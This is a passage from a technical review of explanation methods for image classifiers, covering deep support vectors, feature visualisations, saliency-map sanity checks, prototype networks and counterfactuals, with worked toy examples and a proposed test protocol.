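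Lee and colleagues interpret the result differently. They note that it resembles an adversarial attack, in which someone computes a tiny change to a picture that makes a network misclassify it, but they stress that they only combined two images and ran no gradient descent on the mixed picture. They conclude that DSVs play a significant role in explaining how the model classifies because they are so dense with information.

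The DSV clearly contains something to which the network responds strongly. But the search made the DSV by running gradient descent through the same network, with "deer" as the target. Unlike an ordinary attack, the search did not tailor the change to this particular dog. The preprint suggests using DSVs for "global adversarial attacks", which would work on many pictures at once.

The test does not rule out that the network relies on antlers, either. The network might detect antlers too faint for people to see, or the dog picture might already have been close to the deer boundary. One could separate these possibilities by blurring the DSV, which keeps large shapes such as antlers, and subtracting the blurred version from the original, which leaves the fine detail. One would then add each part, scaled to 1% of the picture's norm, to several hundred dog pictures and count how many the network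 classifies as deer. A real deer photograph and random noise, scaled to the same norm, would serve as controls. If the fine detail changes far more predictions than the blurred part, the visible antlers are not the main reason for the DSV's effect.

### How optimised images can mislead

Optimising an image often produces faint patterns of this kind. *Probing the Probes* (2025) describes them in images optimised to match a concept vector, a direction in a network's activations that represents a concept such as "cat". Optimising for the match alone often produces high-frequency artifacts like those in adversarial examples. Altering the image at random after each step pushes it towards the statistics of natural images. The results then show exaggerated features related to the concept, though they can still be hard to interpret. The DSV search also uses random alterations, but the mixing test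 suggests that they may leave some patterns that people can't see.

Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) note in *VITAL* that older methods often produce artifacts or repetitive patterns, so they guide the optimisation with the statistics of features in real images. This should make the generated images easier to understand, but like any prior, these statistics could add a feature to an image that the network ignores.

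The most direct evidence comes from *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023). It studies feature visualisations, which are images optimised to activate one unit of a network as strongly as possible. If such an image for "cat" shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate mostly the same intermediate units as photographs of cats do.

Geirhos and colleagues tested this on Inception-V1, an ImageNet classifier, by comparing activations layer by layer. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class, and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. Through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the visualisations scored close to 0 against photographs of their own class, so an image optimised for the cat class was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of another class would be. The similarity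 rose in the last third, but they warn that similar activations in those layers can still arise along different paths.

Anyone with a set of DSVs could run the same check by passing the deer DSVs and images of real deer and real horses through the network and comparing their activations in each layer. A poor result would be a reason to distrust the DSVs, but the check cannot establish that they are reliable.

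Geirhos and colleagues also show how much a network's behaviour on an optimised image can differ from its normal behaviour. They built a small circuit into Inception-V1 that detects whether the input is a natural image or a visualisation in progress, and sends each along a different path. The detector was right 99.49% of the time. With this circuit, the visualisations could show anything the researchers chose, including the Mona Lisa, while accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A second method, tested on a ResNet-50, used units that are inactive on natural images. It made the visualisations of all 512 units in a layer nearly identical without changing accuracy.

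These networks were deliberately rigged, which is mainly a concern if the network's supplier wants to deceive an auditor. The same trick might work against a DSV search that starts from noise, since a detector could probably recognise the search's images too, but nobody seems to have tried it.

Geirhos and colleagues prove a more general limit as well. Knowing where a function is highest and lowest reveals very little about its values elsewhere, even if the function is linear. For example, take two pixels with values between 0 and 1 and the functions

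$$f(x)=0.9x_1+0.1x_2,\qquad g(x)=0.1x_1+0.9x_2 .$$

Both functions have their maximum of 1 at $(1,1)$ and their minimum of 0 at $(0,0)$, so their visualisations are the same. But at $(1,0)$ the first function is 0.9 and the second is 0.1, so we can't even tell from the visualisations whether the value there is closer to 1 or to 0.

This theorem does not apply directly to support vectors. An SVM's support vectors and their multipliers determine its weights exactly, whereas a function's highest point does not determine the function. DSVs would share this advantage only if they reproduced most of a network's weights, and whether they do is still unknown. Someone looking at the pictures also doesn't use the multipliers or compute any gradients, so for them a DSV is much like any other optimised image.

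Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to explore a network, not to confirm a claim about it, and always combining them with other evidence, such as real images. Looking at DSVs is a reasonable way to form the hypothesis that a network relies on antlers, but testing it requires other images.

### Recovering planted squares

One way to test how often the extracted images lead people to the right rule is to plant a shortcut in the training data, so that researchers know in advance what the network may have learned. Mehmanchi, Nouri and Sabokrou (2023) did this in *Revealing Model Biases*, using Haim and colleagues' search for training images. They hypothesized that if a network relies on an irrelevant shortcut, the search will recover the main objects in its training images poorly.

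They used small fully connected networks that sort CIFAR-10 images into animals and vehicles. Each network in the main comparison had 100 training images, 50 per class. The shortcut was a small square, white for animals and black for vehicles, and it came in three levels of difficulty:

- Level one puts the square in the top left corner of every image.
- Level two chooses three random positions for each class and puts the square at one of them.
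- Level three does the same with five positions for each class.

The test images never contained squares, so a network that had learned only the square would do badly on them.

Mehmanchi and colleagues matched recovered images to training images and scored each pair by SSIM, as Haim and colleagues had, then averaged the ten highest scores. They used only ten because most of the recovered images were poor, even for networks without a shortcut.

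On CIFAR-10, the level-one network had the lowest test accuracy and SSIM, and the animals and vehicles recovered from it were hard to recognise. The networks with level-two and level-three squares scored higher on both measures than the network trained on clean images. Mehmanchi and colleagues suggest that a shortcut that is hard to detect may improve what a network learns. But the improvement could easily be chance, because they trained only one network per level, each on 100 images.

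An appendix repeats the experiment without level two on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, with food and animals as the two classes.

| Training images | Test accuracy | Mean SSIM of the ten best matches |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.692 | 0.680 |
| Easy shortcut (level one) | 0.650 | 0.635 |
| Hard shortcut (level three) | 0.682 | 0.698 |

The easy shortcut again has the lowest value in both columns. But the hard shortcut has a higher SSIM than the clean images and a lower accuracy, contrary to the hypothesis. The differences are also small. Tiny ImageNet has 50 validation images per category, and each of the two classes combines five categories, so the test set may have contained 500 images. In that case, the networks in the clean, easy and hard conditions classified 346, 325 and 341 correctly. The uncertainty in the difference between two such networks is about 3 percentage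 points, so even the 4.2-point gap between the clean and easy conditions is not conclusive.

Mehmanchi and colleagues explain the hard shortcut's high SSIM by noting that squares are easy to recover. This is probably right, but it reveals a problem with the score. The training images include the squares, so a search can raise its SSIM by recovering the shortcut's square.

**Why an easy shortcut might spoil recovery.** The earlier deer and moose example supports part of the hypothesis. Both animals had antlers, and the SVM's weights were $(0,1)$. If neither had antlers, the training points would be $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, but the weights would be the same, so no search could recover from them whether the animals had antlers. Similarly, a network that classifies by the corner square alone may keep little information about the animals and vehicles in the rest of the picture.

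Poor recovery is still weak evidence of a shortcut, because larger initial weights, unfinished training, few margin examples or unsuitable search settings can also cause it. Judging whether a score is low also requires a clean network for comparison, and someone who suspects that a data set contains a shortcut usually doesn't have a clean copy to train one on.

Even when a shortcut is the cause, the score doesn't show which one. An SSIM of 0.635 would fit a coloured border, a camera watermark or a difference in brightness equally well. To identify the square as the shortcut, a person has to see it in the recovered images, notice that its colour or position differs between the classes, and test whether changing it changes the predictions.

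A second CIFAR-10 experiment shows the opposite problem, that good recovery could hide a shortcut. Mehmanchi and colleagues halved the contrast of the vehicles and doubled that of the animals, which they consider closer to a real bias. The network reached 69.1% accuracy on unaltered test images, and the mean SSIM was 0.577. Because the objects were clearly visible in the recovered images, they concluded that the network had learned the objects. It may also have learned the contrast, since a recovered picture can show a recognisable truck and still have low contrast. Raising the contrast of vehicles in held-out images and lowering that of animals would show whether the network uses contrast to classify them.

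SSIM scores can't be meaningfully compared between data sets. With 500 clean training images, a network that sorted MNIST digits into odd and even reached 89.8% accuracy but a mean SSIM of 0.186. The equivalent CIFAR-10 network had a lower accuracy, 77.1%, but a higher SSIM, 0.518. The search recovers the MNIST digits well but fills the black background with noise, which lowers the SSIM because most of each image is background. Mehmanchi and colleagues accept that SSIM is unsuitable here and that a person has to look at the images.

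They say the method needs no test data, but it does need the training images on the margin, because the SSIM compares the recovered images with those. They suggest replacing this comparison with human judgement or an image-quality measure that needs no original. Either would let someone use the method with only the weights. Someone who has the training images can test a suspected square more directly by covering it and counting how many predictions change.

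### A test protocol

A convincing test of the claim that the network recognises deer by their antlers needs controls and more pictures than Lee and colleagues edited.

1. Show the DSVs to several people who do not know the hypothesis, and ask each to list features that distinguish the classes. Include the DSVs of the competing classes. Keep only features that most of the readers list independently.
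2. Write down the rule before editing anything, in a form that could turn out false. For example: "Removing the antlers from a deer picture changes the prediction more often than removing an equally large piece of something else." Fix the number of pictures and the smallest effect that would matter.
3. Draw the pictures at random from images that the network did not train on, and that nobody used to think of the rule. They should be deer with visible antlers that the network classifies correctly.
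4. Make two copies of each picture. Remove the antlers from one, and make a control edit to the other with the same tool. The control should alter the same number of pixels by about the same amount. Whoever makes the edits should not see the predictions.
5. Record the new class and the change in margin. A large drop in margin matters even when the class stays the same.
6. Run the reverse test. Add antlers to horses, and add a shape of the same size and darkness, such as a branch, to copies of the same horses.

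Two controls are worth running. Erasing a piece of sky shows how much damage the editing tool does. Erasing part of a leg is a more demanding control because it also removes part of the deer, so it tests whether antlers matter more than other parts of the body.

The last two kinds of edit test different things. If removing antlers often changes "deer" to another label, the network depends on them. If adding antlers often changes "horse" to "deer", they can be enough to override the rest of the picture. A network might show only one of these effects.

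None of this shows whether DSVs are a good source of hypotheses, so the same people should also examine a network with a planted shortcut. One can train it on the same data with, say, a white square on most of the deer, then extract its DSVs and mix them with those from a clean network. If the readers can't find the square, their failure to find a shortcut in the original network is only weak evidence that it has none. If they report squares in the clean network too, they are guessing. The planted shortcuts should include some that are harder to see than a white square, such as a slight change in contrast.

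It also helps to train a third network with a decoy, such as a white square placed on half the images of every class so that it gives no information about the class. The square might still appear in the DSVs, because they resemble training images. Readers who name it as a rule are describing the training data rather than the network's decision rule. The editing test should reveal this mistake, because removing the square should have no more effect than the control edit.

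### An invented example

Suppose a team follows this protocol with 200 held-out pictures of antlered deer, all of which the network first classifies as deer. After the team removes the antlers, 120 stay "deer". After the control edit, 170 do. (These numbers are invented.)

Looking only at the first edit, one might say that antlers matter for 40% of the pictures, because 80 of the 200 changed class. But 30 pictures, or 15%, also changed class after the control edit. The estimated effect of the antlers is the difference,

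$$\frac{170-120}{200}=25\text{ percentage points}.$$

Because both edits are made to the same pictures, the uncertainty depends on how many pictures give different results under the two edits. Suppose the results are as follows.

| | "Deer" after control edit | Other class after control edit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Deer" without antlers | 110 | 10 | 120 |
| Other class without antlers | 60 | 20 | 80 |
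| Total | 170 | 30 | 200 |

With $b=60$ and $c=10$ pictures that changed class after only one of the edits, the standard error is

$$\frac{1}{200}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{200}}\approx0.038,$$

so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 18 to 32 percentage points. The team can be fairly sure that removing antlers does more than the control edit.

The result supports a weaker rule than the DSVs might suggest. The network still recognises 60% of these deer without their antlers, so it must also use something else, perhaps the shape of the body or a forest background. One or two pictures are not enough to test the rule. If an irrelevant edit, such as the control edits, changes the class 15% of the time, a change of class in a single picture could easily have nothing to do with the antlers.

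The 25-point figure is also a better basis than the 40-point one for predicting the loss of accuracy in winter, because real winter photographs contain no marks from an editing tool. It applies only to deer that would otherwise have antlers. If half the deer photographs in a collection show antlers, the loss of those antlers would lower accuracy across all deer photographs by about 12.5 points, before counting any effect of snow. The team could test this prediction against the network's accuracy on real photographs of antlerless deer.

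## Comparison with feature attribution and prototypes

Someone has to suspect that a classifier relies on antlers before anyone can test whether it does. DSVs can raise such suspicions, as can heat maps, typical examples, prototype networks and images on the decision boundary, and each gives a different kind of answer.

A toy classifier makes them easier to compare. It separates deer from horses using two features between 0 and 1, antlers $a$ and body shape $s$, and classifies an animal as a deer if

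$$f(a,s)=\min(1,\,a+s)-0.5$$

is positive. An antlered deer is at $(1,1)$, an antlerless deer at $(0,1)$ and a horse at $(0,0)$. Either feature is enough for "deer", so both deer score 0.5 and the classifier will do well in winter.

### Heat maps

The simplest attribution method takes the gradient of the score with respect to each input. At $(1,1)$ both derivatives are zero, because slightly reducing either feature doesn't change the score, so the heat map is blank even though the classifier uses both features.

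Integrated gradients avoid this problem by adding up gradients along a straight line from a baseline input $\bar x$, such as a black image, to the input $x$. The attribution to feature $j$ is

$$(x_j-\bar x_j)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\big(\bar x+\alpha(x-\bar x)\big)\,d\alpha .$$

In the toy example with the baseline $(0,0)$, each derivative is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second, so antlers and body shape get 0.5 each. The attributions add up to the input's score minus the baseline's, here $0.5-(-0.5)=1$.

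Integrated gradients therefore give antlers half the credit for recognising a deer, even though the classifier would recognise it just as well without them. This is a valid way to divide credit, but it doesn't show whether the classifier will recognise deer in winter, when their antlers are gone. The factor $x_j-\bar x_j$ also means that a black pixel always gets zero when the baseline is black, so dark antlers may be missing from the map however much they matter.

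Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the class score and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. It divides the relevance of each unit among the units in the layer below, in proportion to what they contributed:

$$R_j=\sum_k\frac{a_jw_{jk}}{\sum_{j'}a_{j'}w_{j'k}}\,R_k,$$

where $a_j$ is the output of unit $j$ and $w_{jk}$ is its weight in unit $k$. If a unit has relevance 3 and its two inputs contributed 4 and 2, they get 2 and 1. Practical versions use different rules in different layers, so two LRP maps of the same prediction can differ.

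Each of these maps explains one prediction. Lee and colleagues claim that DSVs surpass such methods because local explanations can't provide a global decision criterion. That is true of a single map, but one could outline the antlers in several hundred photographs of deer and measure how much of the attribution falls inside the outlines. The result would describe the class as a whole, but only for a feature that someone had already thought to check.

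### Does the map depend on the network?

A heat map can look convincing but give little information about the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed two tests for this problem. In the first, they replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down, and checked whether the maps changed. In the second, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

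Guided backpropagation, which computes gradients but discards negative values at each ReLU on the backward pass, failed the first test because its maps barely changed no matter how many layers were randomized. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no neural network, so a crisp outline of antlers in such a map may show only that antlers have sharp edges. Plain gradients and GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer to highlight regions of the image, passed both tests.

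With integrated gradients, a bird was still visible in the map after several blocks of the network had been randomized, but the signs of the attributions were scrambled almost immediately. The shape survives because the method multiplies the averaged gradient by the difference between the input and a baseline. On MNIST with a black baseline, that difference is zero for every background pixel, so the outline of the digit appears whatever the weights are.

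*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that failing these tests is weaker evidence against a saliency method than it seems. It used images that contained more than one object, such as a digit and a shape, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object, and its maps for trained and random networks were clearly different. In an ordinary photograph of a bird, the bird is both the most prominent object and the one that determines the label, so even a faithful map may look like the output of an edge detector.

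*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) compared the randomisation test with one that replaces patches of an image with blurred copies and measures the effect on the prediction. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP predicted this effect better than gradients or integrated gradients did, roughly the reverse of their ranking under randomisation.

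They give two reasons. First, the similarity scores used to compare maps are lowest when the maps are unrelated noise, so a method that returned random numbers would pass. Gradient maps of ReLU networks are noisy, which helps their scores. Second, randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If a pixel has no effect on the output of the lower layers, it can't affect the upper layers, whatever their weights are, so a faithful map should give that pixel no relevance before or after randomisation.

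Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, propose two repairs. The first averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the input before making the comparison. This narrowed the largest gap in similarity between methods only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on a VGG-16. The second measures how much the entropy $H$ of a map's values rises when all the weights become random:

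$$\frac{H_{\text{random}}-H_{\text{trained}}}{H_{\text{trained}}}.$$

A method whose output is noise gets a score of about zero here because its maps are equally disordered in both cases. An edge detector gets exactly zero. This closes the loophole that Binder and colleagues found. None of the ten attribution methods was consistently the best across four combinations of network and data set.

The original procedure remains in use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomises its network from the output layer down and presents the low correlation between the maps before and after as evidence that the model uses the highlighted regions. Noise would also give a low correlation, so the test shows that the maps depend on the weights but not that they are right.

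DSVs should get the same kind of test. If a search on a network with random weights still produced antlers, the antlers would have to come from the starting image or the priors. The shuffled-weights control suggested earlier would test for this, but nobody seems to have run it.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Heat maps have helped to expose some shortcuts, such as a classifier that recognised wolves by the snow behind them. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether heat maps also help when nobody knows which shortcut to look for. They planted a signal (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) in the training images of a single class. The models were trained to estimate age from hand X-rays, grade knee X-rays or identify dog breeds.

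To find out which networks relied on the signal, they added it to images of other classes and counted how often the prediction changed to the class with the planted signal. They called a network "spurious" if this happened more than 85% of the time and "normal" if it happened less than 10% of the time for every signal and class. This is the same idea as adding antlers to horses, and it gave them a known answer to test the explanations against.

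The table gives SSIM scores comparing heat maps of images that contain the tag with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. SmoothGrad averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the input.

| Method | Hand X-rays, spurious network | Hand X-rays, normal network | Dogs, spurious network | Dogs, normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
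| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

For dogs, the scores are nearly the same whether or not the network relies on the tag. This may be partly because SSIM also gives higher scores to maps that are blank where the ideal map is blank. But the result suggests that a heat map highlighting antlers may also look much the same whether or not the network relies on them.

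When the images contained no tag, the map had nothing to highlight. The maps of spurious and normal networks differed, with SSIM scores of only 0.32 to 0.42 for the first three methods. But two normal networks trained from different seeds might also give different maps, and an engineer with a single network has no normal one to compare it with. None of the four methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when it was present.

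Other types of explanation had the same weakness. Concept activation tests whether a class score increases in the direction of a concept that the user defines with examples. It detected the tag and the stripes only when the user tested for them, and even then it did not reliably detect the blur. Ranking training images by their influence on a prediction returned more images with the planted signal, but only if the user chose a test image that contained it.

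*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic and claims that some post-hoc explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. It proposes a measure for comparing all types of explanation. Even if explanations differ measurably between networks, a person still has to notice and interpret the difference.

Generated DSVs may have an advantage in finding shortcuts, because the search makes its own images and nobody has to choose one that contains the shortcut. If a network relies on a tag, for example, the tag might appear in the generated images. The closest evidence comes from Mehmanchi and colleagues, who recovered planted squares, though they used a different search on very small networks. A shortcut such as a blurred background would be much harder to spot, since generated images are often blurry.

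### Why even an SVM needs attribution

An SVM's true support vectors are known, so its users don't have to worry about false solutions or image priors. Even so, *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* (Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to attribute an SVM's predictions to its input features.

They start with an SVM that measures similarity with a Gaussian function:

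$$f(x)=\sum_i\lambda_iy_i\,e^{-\gamma\|x-u_i\|^2}+b,$$

where $u_i$ are the support vectors and $\gamma$ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. This score is difficult to attribute because it has peaks near the support vectors. In the earlier deer and moose example, the support vectors are a deer at $(1,1)$ and a moose at $(1,-1)$, where the first coordinate is antlers and the second is body shape. With equal multipliers $\lambda$, $b=0$ and $\gamma=3$, an animal at $(1,1.2)$ is even further from the moose than the deer is. But the derivative of its score with respect to body shape is about $-1.06\lambda$, because it has moved past the peak at the deer. The gradient alone would suggest that a more deer-like body counts against "deer".

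Bley and colleagues rewrite the SVM as a network with three layers. The first layer has one unit for each pair of a positive support vector $u_i$ and a negative one $u_j$:

$$z_{ij}=2(u_i-u_j)\cdot(x-m_{ij})+\frac1\gamma\log\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_j},$$

where $m_{ij}$ is the midpoint of the pair. The second layer takes a smooth maximum over the positive support vectors, and the third takes a smooth minimum over the negative ones. If $b=0$, the output simplifies to

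$$g(x)=\frac1\gamma\log\frac{\sum_{i\in +}\lambda_ie^{-\gamma\|x-u_i\|^2}}{\sum_{j\in -}\lambda_je^{-\gamma\|x-u_j\|^2}} .$$

This is positive exactly when the positive support vectors outweigh the negative ones, so $g$ has the same decision boundary as $f$. Taking logarithms removes the peaks. When $b$ is not zero, it becomes an extra term in one of the two pooling layers.

For the deer and the moose there is only one pair, and the rewritten score is

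$$g(x)=2\,(0,2)\cdot\big(x-(1,0)\big)=4x_2 .$$

The subtraction $u_i-u_j$ cancels the antlers because both animals have them. Without it, a person would have to compare the two classes by eye.

With more support vectors, different pairs dominate in different places. An LRP rule gives each pair a share of the score according to how strongly it dominates at $x$, then divides that share among the features. If $p_i$ and $p_j$ are the shares of the two support vectors, the attribution is

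$$\sum_{i,j}p_ip_j\,(x-\eta\,m_{ij})\odot2(u_i-u_j),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies feature by feature and $\eta$, between 0 and 1, sets the reference point. A hundred support vectors in each class give 10,000 pairs, but the double sum splits into two single sums, so the computation costs about as much as evaluating the SVM twice.

To test the attributions, Bley and colleagues removed features from most to least important according to each attribution, recording $+1$ while the SVM's prediction stayed the same and $-1$ once it changed. They averaged these values, so a lower score means the attribution ranked the important features nearer the top. Occlusion removes one feature at a time, and SHAP averages over many orders of removal.

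| Data set | LRP on the rewritten SVM | Occlusion | SHAP | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast ultrasound images | 0.040 | 0.185 | 0.345 | 0.338 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.354 | 0.494 | 0.587 | 0.586 |
| Wine quality | 0.277 | 0.359 | 0.326 | 0.355 |
| Car evaluation | 0.058 | 0.090 | 0.023 | 0.035 |
| Catalysts | −0.116 | −0.186 | −0.040 | −0.047 |

Their method came first or second on 8 of 11 data sets. The biggest gains were on images, where SHAP was at a disadvantage because it removed pixels in only ten random orders, very few for images with hundreds of pixels. Using more orders would make SHAP more accurate but even slower.

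In the wine example, each support vector is a wine near the decision boundary, described by a list of chemical measurements. The attributions indicate that in wines with little chloride, a moderate amount of sugar counts most towards high quality, whereas in wines with a lot of chloride, more sugar steadily lowers the predicted quality. This pattern would be very hard to see by reading through the support vectors alone.

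The rewriting doesn't transfer to deep networks, because it relies on similarity being a function of the distance between inputs. A network's similarity function is the dot product of gradients, which isn't a function of that distance. Even with a perfect set of DSVs, we would need a second step, such as the editing test, to find out which features matter.

### Typical examples and prototype networks

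One common way to choose prototypes is to select a small set of examples whose similarity to any point $x$ is close, on average, to that of the whole data set. The remaining mismatch is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^nk(x,x_i)-\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^mk(x,p_j),$$

where $k$ measures similarity, $x_i$ are the $n$ training examples and $p_j$ are the $m$ prototypes. Where the mismatch is positive, the prototypes under-represent the data, and examples from those regions can be shown alongside the prototypes as "criticisms".

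Suppose 90 of 100 training deer have antlers, and $k$ is 1 for two deer of the same kind and 0 otherwise. If the only prototype is an antlered deer, the mismatch is $0.9-1=-0.1$ for antlered deer and $0.1-0=0.1$ for antlerless ones. An antlerless deer is therefore the criticism. This pair of pictures is quite useful to somebody worried about winter photographs, because it shows that antlers are typical but some training deer lack them.

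But the calculation that selects prototypes and criticisms doesn't involve the classifier, so the toy classifier that accepts either feature would have the same ones as a classifier that uses only antlers. Measuring similarity in the network's last hidden layer would make the selection depend on the network, but the selected examples would still describe how the network arranges the deer, not how it separates them from horses. Representer points come closer to explaining a trained network's decisions because their contributions add up to the score.

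Prototype networks build the examples into the classifier. *Learning Support and Trivial Prototypes for Interpretable Image Classification* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known design, ProtoPNet. A convolutional network turns an image into a grid of feature vectors. Each class has a fixed number of prototypes, which are vectors of the same kind. For each prototype, ProtoPNet finds the most similar vector in the grid, and a final linear layer turns these similarities into class scores.

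Training has three stages:

1. Train the convolutional layers and the prototypes with the last layer fixed. Each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for the others. Besides the classification loss, one term pulls each image towards a prototype of its own class and another pushes it away from those of other classes.
2. Replace each prototype with the nearest feature vector from a training image, so that it corresponds to a real patch that a person can look at.
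3. Train the last layer, with a penalty that shrinks the weights between prototypes and the wrong classes.

The antler question now has a direct answer. If an antler prototype has a weight of 1 for "deer", and its similarity is 0.9 for a summer photograph and 0.2 for a winter one, the change lowers the deer score by 0.7. Whether the prediction changes depends on the other prototypes, but all of these numbers can be read from the network. (The values are invented.)

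Wang and colleagues noticed that ProtoPNet's two extra terms push prototypes far from the decision boundary, the opposite of where an SVM's support vectors lie. They call these "trivial" prototypes and add a second branch with "support" prototypes. In that branch, training increases

$$\sum_{c_1<c_2}\ \min_{p\in c_1,\;q\in c_2}p\cdot q,$$

where $p$ and $q$ are prototypes of two different classes, scaled to length 1. For each pair of classes, this pulls together the two prototypes that are least alike. If there are two classes with one prototype each and equal weights, the boundary lies halfway between them. Raising their dot product from 0 to 0.5 reduces the angle between them from 90 to 60 degrees and brings each one from 45 to 30 degrees from the boundary.

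The combined model, ST-ProtoPNet, adds the scores of the two branches. Wang and colleagues report that it was more accurate than earlier prototype networks on bird, car and dog data sets, and scored better on interpretability measures. Combining two classifiers often improves accuracy by itself, so the fairest comparison is with a model that has two branches of the same type.

They also report that support prototypes tend to fall on the bird, car or dog, while trivial ones often show the background. This makes sense if different species have similar bodies but live in different places. A patch of sea may be an easy sign of an albatross and so lie far from the boundary. Removing such prototypes probably makes a better classifier, but it doesn't explain a classifier that already relies on the sea.

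These prototypes resemble support vectors only in their position. They have no multipliers that express the weights as a sum, and their number is fixed in advance. They also have the same problem as in the deer and moose example, because the contributions of antler prototypes in both classes would largely cancel.

*PIP-Net*, a later prototype network, uses a sparse linear layer so that only a few prototypes affect each class. *PIP-Net* (2023) presents the direct link between prototypes and classes as a way to prevent the unfaithful explanations that post-hoc methods can give. That holds for the last step, since the class score is a sum over prototypes, but people may still not understand what a prototype detects. If a patch shows an antler against the sky, the similarity might depend on the antler's shape, the contrast or the sky. Each feature vector in a deep network can also depend on a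 much larger part of the image than the displayed patch.

*Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022) examined ProtoPNets with test accuracies of 75.9% on 200 bird species and 97.0% on 30 ImageNet classes, and found that the prototype patches were hard to identify when shown on their own. Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, add that the prototypes usually repeat the same concepts. Five patches of antler could therefore be one feature counted five times, which would make the evidence for antlers look stronger than it is.

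A more basic limitation is that ProtoPNet and related models have to be trained as prototype networks. Replacing a classifier that is already in use with a prototype network explains only the replacement's decisions, not those of the original classifier.

### Going straight to the boundary

Much of the difficulty with DSVs comes from the theory that connects them to the boundary. Someone who only wants to see images on the boundary can search for such images directly.

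A counterfactual is a version of an input changed, usually as little as possible, so that the classifier assigns it to another class. For a linear classifier, the earlier calculation of the distance to the boundary also gives this smallest change.

For the deer at $(1,1)$ in the linear deer and moose example, where the weights are $(0,1)$, that step leads to $(1,0)$. The antlers stay and the body shape changes, which correctly shows that the SVM ignores antlers. In the toy deer and horse classifier, the nearest boundary point to $(1,1)$ is $(0.25,0.25)$. Both features have to shrink, so this counterfactual also shows that losing the antlers alone is not enough to change the classification, which the equal attributions of 0.5 did not show.

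Another method starts from two images that the classifier assigns to different classes, such as a deer and a horse. It classifies the midpoint of the line between them, keeps the half whose ends have different classes, and repeats. After 20 steps, it has located a point where the predicted class changes to within about a millionth of the line's length. With two classes, this needs only the predicted labels, so it works even on a classifier accessible only through a web service.

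A point is on the decision boundary if its two highest class scores are equal, however the classifier was trained. This is easy to check and requires no theorem about margins. It holds even with batch normalisation, Adam and early stopping, which all weaken the case for DSVs.

Points on the decision boundary have a margin of zero, so they are not support vectors, and they provide information about the training data only if the boundary itself does.

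Counterfactuals can also be unrealistic. The smallest change that switches the prediction from deer to horse is often invisible noise, and the midpoint between two photographs looks like a double exposure. One remedy is to interpolate between an image generator's internal codes for the deer and the horse instead of between their pixels. The intermediate images look natural, but which features change together depends on the generator. If most antlerless deer in its training data stand in snow, it may add snow when it removes the antlers, and the counterfactual won't show which change affected the prediction.

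The edits that Lee and colleagues made with the DSV search to change an image's class, such as adding antlers to a flower, are counterfactuals of this kind. The control run proposed earlier, which omits the stationarity term, would show whether such edits require the KKT conditions.

### What people can do with the explanations

These explanations are all meant to help people understand a classifier, but relatively few studies measure whether they do. The 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues included 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. They saw a dog-breed classifier's predictions, either alone or with one type of explanation, and rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some were warned that the classifier might rely on shortcuts. The table gives median ratings.

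| Explanation | Normal, no warning | Spurious, no warning | Normal, warning | Spurious, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who received both a warning and concept activation rejected the spurious classifier. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is effective without a warning. The ratings are a little more favourable to the methods, since heat maps and concept activation lowered the median rating for the spurious classifier from 4 to 3 without lowering it for the normal one. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a hospital or company would need a clearer signal to stop using a model.

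The result for influential training images is the most relevant to support vectors selected from the training set. Seeing these images made people equally doubtful about both classifiers, so it did not help them tell the good classifier from the bad one. However, a large user study by Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), which Adebayo and colleagues cite, found that heat maps were no more effective on image tasks than showing people the nearest training images. How useful examples are probably depends on the task and on how the examples are chosen.

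More recent studies still often measure which explanations people like. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), participants rated heat maps from three networks: an ordinary one, one trained to resist adversarial attacks, and a third that also smoothed its internal feature maps. Average trust rose from 2.02 for the ordinary network to 3.08 and 3.14 for the others, and 58% of participants found the smoothed network's maps the most comprehensible. They described the ordinary network's maps as noisy and praised the smoothed network's maps for matching the object. These ratings don't measure whether participants could predict the network's behaviour, and a map that traces the object neatly might be rated highly even if the network relies on something else in the image.

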